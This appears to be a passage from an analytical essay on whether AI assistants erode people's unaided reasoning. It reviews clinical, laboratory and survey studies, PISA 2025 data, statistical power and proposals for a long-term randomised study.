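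Patients in the later period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the patients were men, who have more. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the software arrived. But they could adjust only for what they had recorded, and for more than a third of patients they didn't know why the doctor had ordered the examination.

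Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They had been in the job for 28 years on average, and they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, so it seems unlikely that they forgot what an adenoma looks like in three months. They may have got used to the software pointing things out, and looked less carefully when it was off. That would be just as bad for the patients, but the doctors would need a reminder to look carefully rather than retraining.

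A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. They counted patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is a rough substitute for counting adenomas. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. Three of the six did better afterwards than before, and three did worse. The seven less experienced doctors had a higher rate while they used the software, but returned to about their starting rate afterwards, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients.

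This trial had no comparison group either, so an improvement in something else could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error also includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Together, the two studies are compatible with either no effect or a modest one.

The Polish result must also be weighed against the software's benefit when it is on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which it raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors did 8.1 points better with it and 6 points worse without it, patients as a whole would benefit as long as it was on for more than about 43% of examinations, though those examined without it would still be worse off.

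### Why none of this shows a lasting decline

The studies differ in how long people used AI and how long afterwards they worked alone, which limits what each of them can show:

| Study | Time with AI | When people worked alone | What a worse result could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Minutes | Immediately | Less learned, less persistence or a contrast effect |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | The same day and a week later | Less learned, though students in fact learned more |
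| Bastani and colleagues | Practice sessions | In a later exam | Less learned |
| Maier and colleagues | Ten problems | Immediately | Less learned or a contrast effect |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 minutes | Immediately | Less learned or a contrast effect |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Three months | On days between days with AI | A lost skill, less care, or another change at the same time |
| Pedersen and colleagues | About 100 or more examinations for most doctors | After giving up the software | A lost skill, less care, or another change at the same time |

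The longest delay before testing was in a trial by Barcaui, which Fan describes, where 120 students took a surprise test 45 days after studying a subject. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. A contrast effect can't last that long. But the result shows only that the chatbot users remembered less of one subject, which they could presumably fix by studying it again.

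The experiments measured the effect of a few minutes of AI use, so they can't show how large it becomes with longer use. If a quarter of an hour with GPT-5 lowers people's scores by 6 points out of 100, the effect has to level off, because at that rate ten hours would lower them by 240 points. It could level off at 7 points or at 50. Someone who copies the answers to 11 problems misses the benefit of practising them, and could probably get most of it back by doing that many problems unaided.

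The gap between people with and without assistants can also grow without anyone getting worse. Suppose two apprentices both score 60 on an unaided test of their trade. After a year, the one who works alone scores 80 and the one with an assistant still scores 60. She has missed 20 points of progress because of the assistant, which is a serious loss at the start of a career, but she is no worse than when she began. If her score had fallen to 50, she would have lost skill as well. Testing people only at the end would not show whether they had lost skill or only failed to improve.

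Long use could also do more harm than the short experiments suggest. Liu and colleagues worry that each task people hand over makes the next one harder to face alone. Maier and colleagues found a hint of this in their trial, where people who asked for one full answer without getting feedback asked for the next one too in 70% of cases. They might have formed a habit within minutes, or some people might just always ask. People could instead come to rely on AI less, as they find out which tasks they need to be able to do alone, or as schools and employers start testing them without it.

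To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years and test them without AI along the way. Fan points out that the largest of the experiments had only about a thousand participants, and that AI companies have records of millions of conversations but don't know how well their users perform without AI.

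## Whether people still judge for themselves while an assistant is present

People who will continue to have an assistant should care whether they notice its mistakes, even if they don't care how well they would do without it. Researchers can test whether people notice by planting mistakes in an assistant's answers and counting how many people catch them.

### Puzzles with an assistant that was sometimes wrong

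*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants, on whether people still judge for themselves while an assistant is present. Participants answered seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, where a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. Most participants had a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

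The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 had no assistant. The rest could consult one, and did so on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they adopted its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People without an assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give a wrong one.

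Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a particular task, such as a sum, but stays in charge of the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the same distinction to set generative AI apart from calculators.

Across the three experiments, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong gave its answer 73% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time.

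The 73% overstates the harm the assistant did, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Someone who already thinks the ball costs 10p doesn't lose a right answer when the assistant gives the same answer. In the first experiment, an assistant that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people consulted it on 53% of those puzzles. Assuming it had no effect on the puzzles where they didn't consult it, they lost about 27 right answers per 100 consultations (14.3 / 0.53). They adopted its wrong answer in 80 of those 100 consultations, so in most of those 80 they would probably have been wrong without it.

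Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from people's answers alone. Someone who read the assistant's explanation carefully and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

The results for confidence are more worrying. People with the assistant were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for people without it. But those with the assistant solved only about 51% of the puzzles, since it was wrong about half the time. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 points for people without the assistant. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident.

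### What rewards and feedback changed

In the third experiment, 450 people did the puzzles online. Some of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, while people without rewards or feedback rejected 20%.

They also adopted slightly more of the assistant's right answers (92%, compared with 88% for people without rewards or feedback), so they had not just become more suspicious, like the reader who rejects true headlines along with false ones. The share of right answers they adopted was 35 points higher than the share of wrong ones, compared with 8 points for the other group.

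The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the effect. If it was mostly the feedback, the effect may not carry over to ordinary life, where people often don't find out that an assistant misled them.

Rewards and feedback also made people better at solving the puzzles on their own. Everyone did one puzzle without the assistant, and 64% of people with rewards and feedback solved it, compared with 42% of those without. When the assistant was wrong, these shares fell to 46% and 31%, drops of about 19 and 12 points. The difference between the drops could easily be chance, because each person did only one puzzle alone. But it makes sense that a wrong answer would do more harm to people who reason better, since they are more likely to solve the puzzle without it.

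### How often an assistant has to be right

These figures make it possible to estimate how accurate an assistant must be before people do better with it than without it. Let *a* be the share of the time that the assistant is right. Let R be people's accuracy when it is right, W their accuracy when it is wrong, and B their accuracy when they work alone. With the assistant, their average accuracy is:

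a × R + (1 − a) × W

This equals B when:

a = (B − W) / (R − W)

In the first experiment, the assistant would have to be right about 36% of the time for people using it to match people working alone: (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5). The margin of error is roughly 10 points either way. For someone who copied every answer, the assistant would have to be right 45.8% of the time, because her accuracy would be the same as the assistant's.

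| Experiment | Solved alone | Solved when assistant right | Solved when assistant wrong | Break-even with optional use | Break-even if copying everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% | 46% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% | 42% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% | 64% |

People who can choose when to use the assistant have a lower break-even accuracy because they catch some of its mistakes, and probably also because they tend to ask about puzzles they would have got wrong. The break-even is higher for people with rewards and feedback because they do better alone. It falls when people are rushed, as in the second experiment, where a 30-second limit cut the share who solved a puzzle alone from 47% to 33%. Under that limit, even someone who copied every answer would have gained from an assistant that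 was right 40% of the time.

In the first experiment, an assistant that was right only half the time still helped people. Those who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, 5 points more than those without it. Their accuracy rose by 25 points when the assistant was right and fell by only 14 when it was wrong, because people get more than half of these puzzles wrong without help.

Current assistants are right far more often than this on such puzzles. If one were right 95% of the time and people used it as they did in the first experiment, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, while someone who copied every answer would solve 95%. Nearly all the shortfall would come from not asking the assistant, and very little from believing its mistakes. People would presumably ask more often if they knew how accurate it was, but the calculation shows that deferring too little can lead to more wrong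 answers than deferring too much.

The break-even figures apply only to puzzles that psychologists chose because people find them misleading. A pharmacist who gets 99.9% of doses right would do worse by copying an assistant that was right 99% of the time. The calculation also counts every mistake equally, but one wrong dose can do more harm than a thousand wrong answers to these puzzles.

### Law school questions with ChatGPT

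The assistant in those experiments was set up to make mistakes, whereas *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested people using ChatGPT, whose mistakes were not planned. In the first study, 246 Americans used ChatGPT to answer 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test, and had to send it at least one message about each question. They then estimated how many they had got right. In a second study, 452 people answered the same questions with ChatGPT or alone, and could earn extra money for an accurate estimate.

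| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, alone | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Fernandes and colleagues summarise the first study as a gain of three points and an overestimate of four. They measured the gain against 3,543 people in earlier research who answered the questions alone and averaged 9.45. Both the gain and the overestimate are about 3.5 points when calculated from the averages.

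They also conclude from a statistical model of the first study that people overestimate themselves more with AI than without it. The second study's averages don't show this, since people overestimated their scores by nearly 4 points with or without AI. ChatGPT raised their scores by 3.6 points and their estimates by 3.5, so on average they had a realistic idea of how much it helped.

Still, ChatGPT made the questions easier for them, and people are usually less overconfident on easier questions. Their scores rose by nearly 4 points but their overestimate stayed the same, which may be a mild sign that people judge themselves less well with an assistant.

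People were also bad at telling which of their answers were wrong, which makes it hard to know which ones to check. In the first study, they were 82% confident on average when they were right and 77% when they were wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, that person would have been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Knowing about AI did not seem to help people estimate their scores accurately. Participants rated their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their skill at using it. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people. The other two ratings had no significant relationship with overestimation. The participants who claimed more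 technical understanding may not have known more about AI. People who overrate their knowledge, like the students who claimed to know about "declarative fractions", might also overrate their test scores.

About 59% of the participants in the first study described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by copying and pasting the questions and accepting the answers. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most people rarely sent more than one message per question. This looks like cognitive surrender, but it did little harm to the heavy users' scores, which averaged 13.0, the same as the whole group's.

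ChatGPT on its own averaged 13.65, slightly more than people who used it. Fernandes and colleagues report that 55% of participants beat that average, but 59 of those 136 people scored exactly 14, only about a third of a point higher. The typical participant would have done about as well by accepting every answer ChatGPT gave. That would have taken less time, and the participant might have known that the score reflected ChatGPT's ability.

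### Two surveys that people cite as proof of decline

Neither of the two best-known studies of AI and critical thinking tested whether people catch an assistant's mistakes. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 occasions when they had used it, and said whether they had thought critically and how the effort compared with doing the same task without AI.

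Participants reported thinking critically on 59% of the occasions. They said AI had reduced the effort on 55% to 79% of occasions, depending on the kind of thinking. The 55% was for evaluating and checking work, which they said took more effort with AI on 16% of occasions. One nurse checked a leaflet ChatGPT had written for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines, but a salesman with a daily quota said he had little time to think about the results.

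These answers describe how hard people felt they were working, and less effort need not mean worse thinking, since a spreadsheet also reduces effort. Lee and colleagues warn that some participants confused making less effort with thinking less critically, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. They also point out that someone who uses an AI's text unedited may have judged it carefully and decided it needed no changes.

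The most quoted result from Lee and colleagues is that people reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that AI could do the task. This could mean that confidence makes people careless, or that people trust AI with easy tasks, which need less thought. One participant who wanted a passage to sound more professional called this a simple task that ChatGPT could do without difficulty. Lee and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causation. They also did not test anyone's thinking, follow anyone over time, or survey people who didn't use AI, so they could not have detected a decline in it.

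The press coverage was less careful. The headline of Berger's *AI might already be warping our brains* (2025) warns that AI may be leaving our judgement "atrophied and unprepared". That phrase comes from the paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues summarise Lisanne Bainbridge's much older argument about automation, and is not a finding of the survey.

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) comes closer to measuring ability. Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more often had lower critical thinking scores. According to PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025), Gerlich asked people to rate their own thinking, tested it with tasks, and also interviewed 50 participants.

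A single survey can't show that anyone's thinking got worse, or whether the AI use or the weaker critical thinking came first. People who find critical thinking hard have more reason to ask AI for help, which would produce the same correlation even if AI did them no harm. Gerlich reports that cognitive offloading statistically explains the link, but this doesn't settle the direction either, because people who dislike hard thinking might offload more and therefore use AI more.

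Age could also produce the correlation, because Gerlich found that younger people used AI more and scored lower. Suppose that young people average 60 on a test and older people average 70, whether or not they use AI. If the two groups are the same size, and 80% of the young and 20% of the old are heavy users, heavy users will average 62 and everyone else 68. AI will seem to lower scores by 6 points even though it has no effect. Researchers can adjust for age and education, but differences they haven't measured, such as how much people enjoy thinking, could still distort the result.

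### When deferring is good reasoning

If an assistant is right more often than its user, following it is usually sensible. Shaw and Nave accept this and write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

Deference is *warranted* when the user has good reason to think the assistant is more reliable than she is on the question, and unwarranted when she follows it regardless. Researchers may not be able to tell the two apart if they only count how often people agree with the assistant. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, to three users. When they reject a wrong answer, they find the right one three-quarters of the time, about as often as Shaw and Nave's participants did.

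| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Rejects mostly wrong answers | 76 | 4 | 80 | 88 |
| Rejects answers at random | 64 | 16 | 80 | 67 |

The discerning user and the user who accepts answers at random both accept 80 answers, but their scores differ by 21 points. The random user looks more independent than someone who accepts everything, because she rejects some answers, yet she scores much worse. The important measure is whether people trust the assistant more when it is right than when it is wrong.

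Even motivated people may not be discerning enough to improve on a good assistant. With rewards and feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about 8% of the right answers and corrected about 37% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if an assistant gave them 100 answers and 90 were right, they would reject about 7 right answers and correct about 4 wrong ones. Their checking would help only if the assistant was right less than about 83% of the time. They would probably reject fewer answers from an assistant that was rarely wrong, so the threshold is likely to be higher. But as assistants improve, users have to become more selective about overruling them.

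People struggle to be selective about which answers they accept when nothing signals that an answer is doubtful. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites research suggesting that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave its wrong answers confidently, without the hesitation an unsure colleague usually shows, so people could catch them only by solving the puzzle themselves, which defeats the purpose of asking. Outside the laboratory, people can often check an answer without redoing all the work. More than a third of Lee and colleagues' participants described comparing AI output with an outside source.

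The design of the assistant can help too. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which people accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they had to wait before seeing them. Maier and colleagues mention prompts that encourage people to reason for themselves and explanations that make an answer easier to verify. Confidence scores might also help, as Shaw and Nave suggest, but only if the scores are well calibrated.

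How much to check also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. If an assistant is wrong about 2% of the time and a quick check catches half of its mistakes, about one check in 100 prevents a mistake. That is worth a minute of a nurse's time if the mistake could harm a patient, but probably not if it would only leave a clumsy sentence in an email.

Sometimes people need to understand an answer as well as have it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) describes software teams that accept AI-written code and gradually stop understanding their own systems. A team may choose to do this to save time, as a company may choose to borrow money, but lost understanding is harder to see than money owed. Even when the code is entirely correct, the team can be unable to decide what to change next because it doesn't understand the system.

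For most assistants, nobody knows how closely users' trust matches the assistant's reliability. This is harder to measure when an assistant is more accurate, because researchers must wait longer to see enough mistakes. Airports have the same problem with baggage screeners, who hardly ever see a real weapon, so they insert fake images of weapons into the scans and record how many the screeners catch. Employers could similarly plant a few errors in an assistant's answers, as long as they told staff and corrected the errors before anyone acted on them. They should also count how many right answers staff reject.

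## Whether population data could show an effect of AI

An employer can learn how well its own staff check an assistant's work by planting errors in that work, but researchers need data on a whole population to find out whether AI is changing how people in it reason.

### Declines that began before chatbots

AI chatbots became available to the public only in late 2022, as the OECD's *Student school life and beyond* points out. By then, PISA reading scores had been falling for ten years and Norwegian conscripts' scores for more than 25. AI assistants can't have started either decline, but they could have made it faster.

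PISA's test dates are convenient for checking this. Students took the 2022 test before chatbots were widely used, and the 2025 test when most students used one. The UK government reports that pupils in England took the 2025 test between February and May. They could therefore have used chatbots for at most two and a half years, from the age of about 13.

Reading scores fell faster after 2022, dropping 14 points in the seven years to 2022 and another 14 in the next three. How much faster depends on when the earlier fall happened. If scores fell steadily from 2015, they lost 2 points a year. At that rate they would have lost 6 more by 2025, which leaves 8 points to explain. If the whole earlier fall came after 2018, they lost 3.5 points a year. At that rate they would have lost 10.5 more by 2025, which leaves only 3.5 points to explain.

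Scores in the other subjects did not fall faster after 2022. Mathematics scores fell by about 13 points before 2022, nearly all of that after 2018, and by 9 points afterwards. That is about 3 points a year both from 2018 to 2022 and after 2022. Science scores fell before 2022 and then stopped falling, just as chatbots arrived. If assistants had quickly damaged teenagers' reasoning in general, science scores should have got worse.

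Someone who blames AI could reply that scores should have recovered once schools reopened after the pandemic, but that chatbots prevented this. PISA data can't rule this out, because nobody knows what the scores would have been without AI.

### Students who use chatbots and students who don't

In 2025, PISA asked students for the first time how often they used chatbots for schoolwork. The OECD reports that about one in five students used them almost daily. Only 14% never or almost never used them for any of the kinds of schoolwork PISA asked about. That share was almost 40% in Japan and 4% in Vietnam, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*.

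Students who never or almost never had AI draft their written assignments averaged 509 points in science, while those who did so every day or almost every day averaged 481. The OECD adjusted these scores for family background. Such adjustments often shrink a gap, but this one should have widened it, because students who don't use AI tend to come from poorer families and still score higher.

The results look different for students who used AI "to help me learn". Those who did so weekly scored about the same as those who never did, according to the OECD, though The Star reports that they did better than everyone else. Daily users scored lower, and so did students who used AI twice a month or less. If each use did a little harm, the students who used it twice a month or less should have scored higher than the weekly users.

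The 28-point gap in science can't all be harm done by AI. The average for all students was 482. If AI drafting were the only reason other students scored below 509, the average without it would have been about 509. The actual average did not change between 2022 and 2025, so without AI drafting, science scores would have risen by about 27 points in three years, after mostly drifting down for a decade. Much more likely, most of the gap comes from differences between the students.

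One such difference is *selection*, where the students who choose to use AI already differed from those who don't. Suppose half of all students would score 530 and the other half 450, whether or not they used AI. If 74% of the students who never use it for drafting came from the stronger half, but only 39% of the daily users did, the two groups would average 509 and 481, which would reproduce the whole gap without AI having any effect. The heavy users need not be lazy, and daily users described themselves as more curious than other students did.

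*Reverse causation* could also produce the gap, as it could in Gerlich's survey, because students who can't write an essay have more reason to have a chatbot write it. The OECD suggests this may also happen between countries, with weaker school systems adopting AI faster to compensate.

Missing answers are another problem. In England, the questionnaire took about half an hour on top of a two-hour test, and students who struggled with the test may have been less willing to finish it. Suppose half of AI users and half of non-users score 530 and the rest score 430, so both groups average 480. If half of the weaker non-users leave the question about AI blank, the remaining non-users will average 497 and will appear to outperform users by 17 points.

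The published scores suggest that something like this happened. Daily users averaged 481 and students who never used AI for drafting averaged 509, yet the average for all students was 482. Either students who used AI less than daily scored lower than the daily users, or many low scorers didn't answer. The adjustment for family background may also have shifted the figures a little.

Missing students can distort averages too. In Catalonia, schools exempted 23.2% of pupils from the 2025 test because of an error, and Catalan News' *PISA tests* (2026) reports that scores rose in all three subjects. The results are invalid, so they are not comparable with earlier ones. American scores are also uncertain. Chalkbeat (2026) reports that responses from schools were incomplete, and that the OECD could not rule out bias or say which direction any bias would go.

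The OECD says its results do not necessarily mean AI harms performance. Sánchez Vera, a professor of educational technology, makes a similar point about technology in general in Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report*. Hong (2026) goes further in the press article *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, writing that PISA found AI "has led to" a drop in test scores, but also quotes the OECD's warning against that interpretation.

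The encouraging results need the same caution. The Star reports that daily users scored 13 points higher in science if they were regularly asked to assess AI-generated information in lessons. But better-off students get such lessons more often. Across all students, the OECD finds no link on average between these lessons and science scores after accounting for student and school backgrounds.

### How small an effect a survey could detect

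If AI lowered unaided reasoning by 0.1 SD in half the population and had no effect on the other half, the average would fall by 0.05 SD, which is 5 points on the PISA scale or 0.75 IQ points.

To detect a fall of 5 points, a survey must estimate the change with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of no more than about 1.8 points. Researchers usually use a 5% significance level, which means they accept a change as real if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. They also usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Because estimates scatter around the true value, the true effect must then be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors in total. Dividing 5 points by 2.8 gives the limit of about 1.8 points.

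A single country's results are much less precise than this. England tested 5,619 pupils in 183 schools, or about 31 in each. Pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of pupils from different schools. On average in OECD countries, about 31% of the variation in science scores is between schools. At that average, with 31 pupils per school, England's effective sample size would be smaller than its actual size by a factor of 1 + 30 × 0.31, or 10.3. Its results would then be about as precise as those from 550 pupils chosen at random from the whole country.

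With a standard deviation of 100 points, the standard error of an average from 550 pupils is 100 / √550, or about 4.3 points. The standard error of a change between two rounds is √2 times as large, or about 6 points. England's standard error is smaller than this because it chooses schools to represent different regions and levels of attainment, but it would have to be less than a third as large for the effect to be detectable.

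Averaging 35 countries reduces the 6 points to about 1, since chance errors in different countries mostly cancel out. That would be precise enough if sampling were the only source of error. But averaging doesn't reduce *link error*, the uncertainty added when researchers put scores from two editions of a test on one scale, using questions that appear in both. If some of those questions have drifted in difficulty, the scale shifts for every country at once.

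A guide from Colombia's Universidad Javeriana lists sampling error as the largest source of uncertainty in PISA, ahead of measurement error and link error. This is true for one country, but link error can easily be larger than sampling error in an average of 35 countries. If sampling contributes 1 point, link error would have to be below √(1.8² − 1²), or about 1.5 points, to keep the total standard error below 1.8 points.

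Repeating more questions reduces link error, but testing more students does not. If the difficulty of each repeated question drifts at random by about 10 points, the link error is 10 / √*n* for *n* repeated questions. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take about 45 repeated questions, and halving that would take four times as many. The OECD warns that it may have to revise its judgements about the quality and comparability of the 2025 data as new evidence emerges.

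Even a survey that could detect a fall of 5 points would not show that AI had caused it, because other changes and uncertainties are about as large or larger:

| Change | Size in PISA points |
|---|---|
| Assumed effect of AI on the average | 5 |
| Fall in reading, 2022–2025 | 14 |
| Fall in mathematics, 2022–2025 | 9 |
| Flynn effect over three years, converted from IQ | About 6 |
| Uncertainty about where reading was heading before AI | About 4.5 |

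The uncertainty in the last row is the difference between the results of assuming that reading scores began their earlier fall in 2015 and in 2018. The OECD's own figures also vary slightly with the method. Mathematics scores fell by 22 points between 2015 and 2025 if only the first and last tests are compared, but by 24 points according to a trend line through all the tests. That 2-point difference is nearly half the size of the assumed effect.

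Comparing countries would help only a little. In Vietnam, 96% of students use AI, compared with about 60% in Japan. If using AI lowered each user's score by 0.1 SD, Vietnam's average score would fall about 3.6 points more than Japan's, but the standard error of that comparison would be more than 8 points. The two countries also differ in many other ways that could affect their scores.

Population data are better at ruling out large effects. If AI had quickly lowered scientific reasoning by 0.3 SD among the 86% of students who used it, the average science score would have fallen by about 26 points. It did not fall, so a decline that large is very unlikely unless something else raised scores by the same amount. But a slow effect could appear later. Children who started school after 2022 will not be old enough for PISA until the 2030s, and they will have had chatbots for their whole education.

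### Tests that an assistant can take

AI also makes unaided reasoning harder to measure. The Americans in Dworak and colleagues' study did online puzzles unsupervised between 2006 and 2018, when they had no assistant that could solve the puzzles for them. If the same survey were run today, participants could use one, so scores could rise even if people's ability fell.

Suppose people used to solve 50% of the puzzles and can now solve only 48% alone. An assistant solves 95%. If one person in ten copies its answers, the average score will be 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 95, or 52.7%. The survey would show a gain of nearly 3 points even though unaided scores had fallen by 2 points. If only about 4% of people copied, that would be enough to hide the decline completely.

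The Star mentions research on 27,000 Chinese students in which AI reduced the time they spent on homework and raised their homework scores, but led to significantly worse exam results. A school that recorded only homework scores would have concluded that its students were learning more. In OECD countries, students reported spending 11% less time on homework in 2025 than in 2022. This may be partly because chatbots are doing some of the work, but teachers may also be setting less homework.

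Other records have the same problem. The head of the UK's exam regulator has warned about students using AI to cheat, especially in coursework. Politicians can have AI write their speeches, so an analysis of language in Congress would now partly measure chatbots' style. Even randomised experiments can understate any effect if they take place online, because people in the group without AI may secretly open an assistant in another window, making the two groups more alike.

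PISA mostly avoids this because students take it under supervision. But supervision is expensive, and it suits short tests better than work that takes weeks or months, such as a dissertation or research paper. For longer work, institutions need another way to find out what the author understands.

Organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without the authors understanding the problem or the field. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its public list for 2027 shows 1,665, even though the organisers limited each author to five.

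For its 2027 conference, STOC allows authors to use AI to write their papers if they disclose it, but they must also submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a listed author appears and explains the work. The talk should reflect the authors' own understanding, and reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

This rule tests whether authors can explain their paper, which the paper itself no longer shows because AI could have written it. The test is not very strict. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the presentation, so someone could rehearse an explanation that an assistant wrote. Reviewers also don't have to watch the video, and nobody asks the speaker questions. Oral exams would be harder to fake, but holding 1,665 of them would take a great deal of experts' time. The organisers describe their rules as experiments.

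The videos also can't show whether researchers understand their work less well than they used to, because nobody collected such videos in 2015. If STOC kept the rule for ten years and had experts rate a random sample of the talks without knowing their dates, it would have the start of a record for comparing researchers' understanding over time. As with any other test, the comparison would have to account for changes in who takes part, in this case who submits papers.

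### A study that could answer the question

Researchers would have to influence who uses AI to separate its effect from everything else that is changing. They can't take chatbots away from most people for years, but they can randomise when schools or employers introduce or restrict an assistant. New York City, for example, has banned AI tools for elementary and middle school students for the 2026–27 school year, according to The Star. If a city drew lots to decide which schools would start such a ban now and which in three years, researchers could use the later group to estimate what would have happened without the ban.

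Letting schools choose their own dates would be much less informative. In PISA 2025, countries where phone bans were more common tended to have lower science scores. The OECD suggests that some school systems may have introduced the bans because their results were poor, so the comparison doesn't show that bans do harm.

A ban at school would not stop students from using AI at home, which would reduce the difference in AI use between students with and without the ban. If the ban reduced the share of heavy users by 30 percentage points, and heavy use lowered unaided reasoning by 0.1 SD, the groups' averages would differ by only 0.03 SD. Detecting this difference with 80% power would take about 17,400 students in each group if researchers could randomise individuals. Randomising whole schools would take more, because students at the same school resemble one another.

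Testing the same people before and after would require considerably fewer participants. If earlier scores correlate with later ones at 0.8, they account for 64% of the variation, and about 6,300 people in each group would be enough. Researchers could then learn more about the effect of AI from 12,600 people than from the 760,000 in PISA. Earlier scores would also show whether people had lost a skill or only failed to improve, which the short trials mostly could not show.

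All participants would take the tests under supervision, on computers the researchers controlled. Participants would answer some questions alone and others with an assistant, in random order, and say how confident they were in each answer. Some of the assistant's answers would contain planted errors. Researchers could then measure unaided performance, assisted performance, calibration and the ability to catch mistakes in the same session.

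A new version of the assistant might raise assisted scores even if people had not changed. Researchers could control for this by keeping an old version running throughout the study and having people use it for some questions and the latest version for others. If scores with the old version fell, the people must have changed, since the assistant had not.

The questions would also have to stay the same and stay secret. Researchers would write a large set at the start and randomly divide it into two halves, which should then be about equally difficult. They would use one half in every round and save the other for the last round. If people in the last round did much better on the reused half than on the new one, the reused questions had probably leaked, or people remembered them from an earlier round.

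Some people would drop out over the years, and those who relied heavily on AI might be more likely to leave because they disliked being tested without it. That would make the effect look smaller than it is. Paying people to return would help, and the researchers should report how many left each group. They should also ask some heavy users, chosen at random, to go a month without an assistant before a test. If their scores recovered, they had been out of practice or put off by the change from working with AI to working without it, rather than permanently worse at reasoning.

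Both sides could agree in advance on what the results would mean. If the people with more access to AI did clearly worse alone after three years, and a month without it made no difference, those who think assistants leave the mind unharmed would have to accept a lasting loss. Those who think a person and a tool should be judged together could still say the loss didn't matter, as long as the same people did better with an assistant and caught its errors as often as everyone else. If they caught fewer errors, that defence would be much weaker, because people need to catch errors when they use an assistant.

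If the groups did not differ, that would show that three years of ordinary use does little harm to the reasoning of people of that age, because a study of this size could rule out a loss of more than about 0.07 SD among the people whose use had changed. AI could still harm the reasoning of children who have used assistants since they learned to read, and testing for that would require a separate study that followed those children from the start.

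### A society's reasoning as a whole

A study like this would still test people individually, but a society can get worse at finding out what is true even if its members do not. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* calls measuring "collective epistemic health" an open problem. This is roughly how well a society's shared sources of knowledge, and its ways of checking them, help people reach the truth and correct mistakes.

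One of the paper's examples shows why tests of individuals could miss a decline. An AI agent writing a report on how investors feel about the market picks up a fictional story from social media about a company about to collapse, and reports it as news. Other AI systems repeat the report. A careful reader who looks for a second and third source will find them and believe the story with some confidence. She has done everything a test of source evaluation would reward, but she is wrong because her sources all go back to the same fictional story.

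The paper suggests several ways to study such problems. Before releasing a new AI agent, developers could simulate a social network of agents, have someone try to delete the evidence of a historical event, and see whether the others notice and restore it. Researchers could also follow users for years, or track what happens to shared stores of knowledge after people start using a new agent. Simulations are quick, but the simulated users may not behave like real people. Studies of real people are more convincing, but deskilling may take years to appear, and by then people may be using very different agents.

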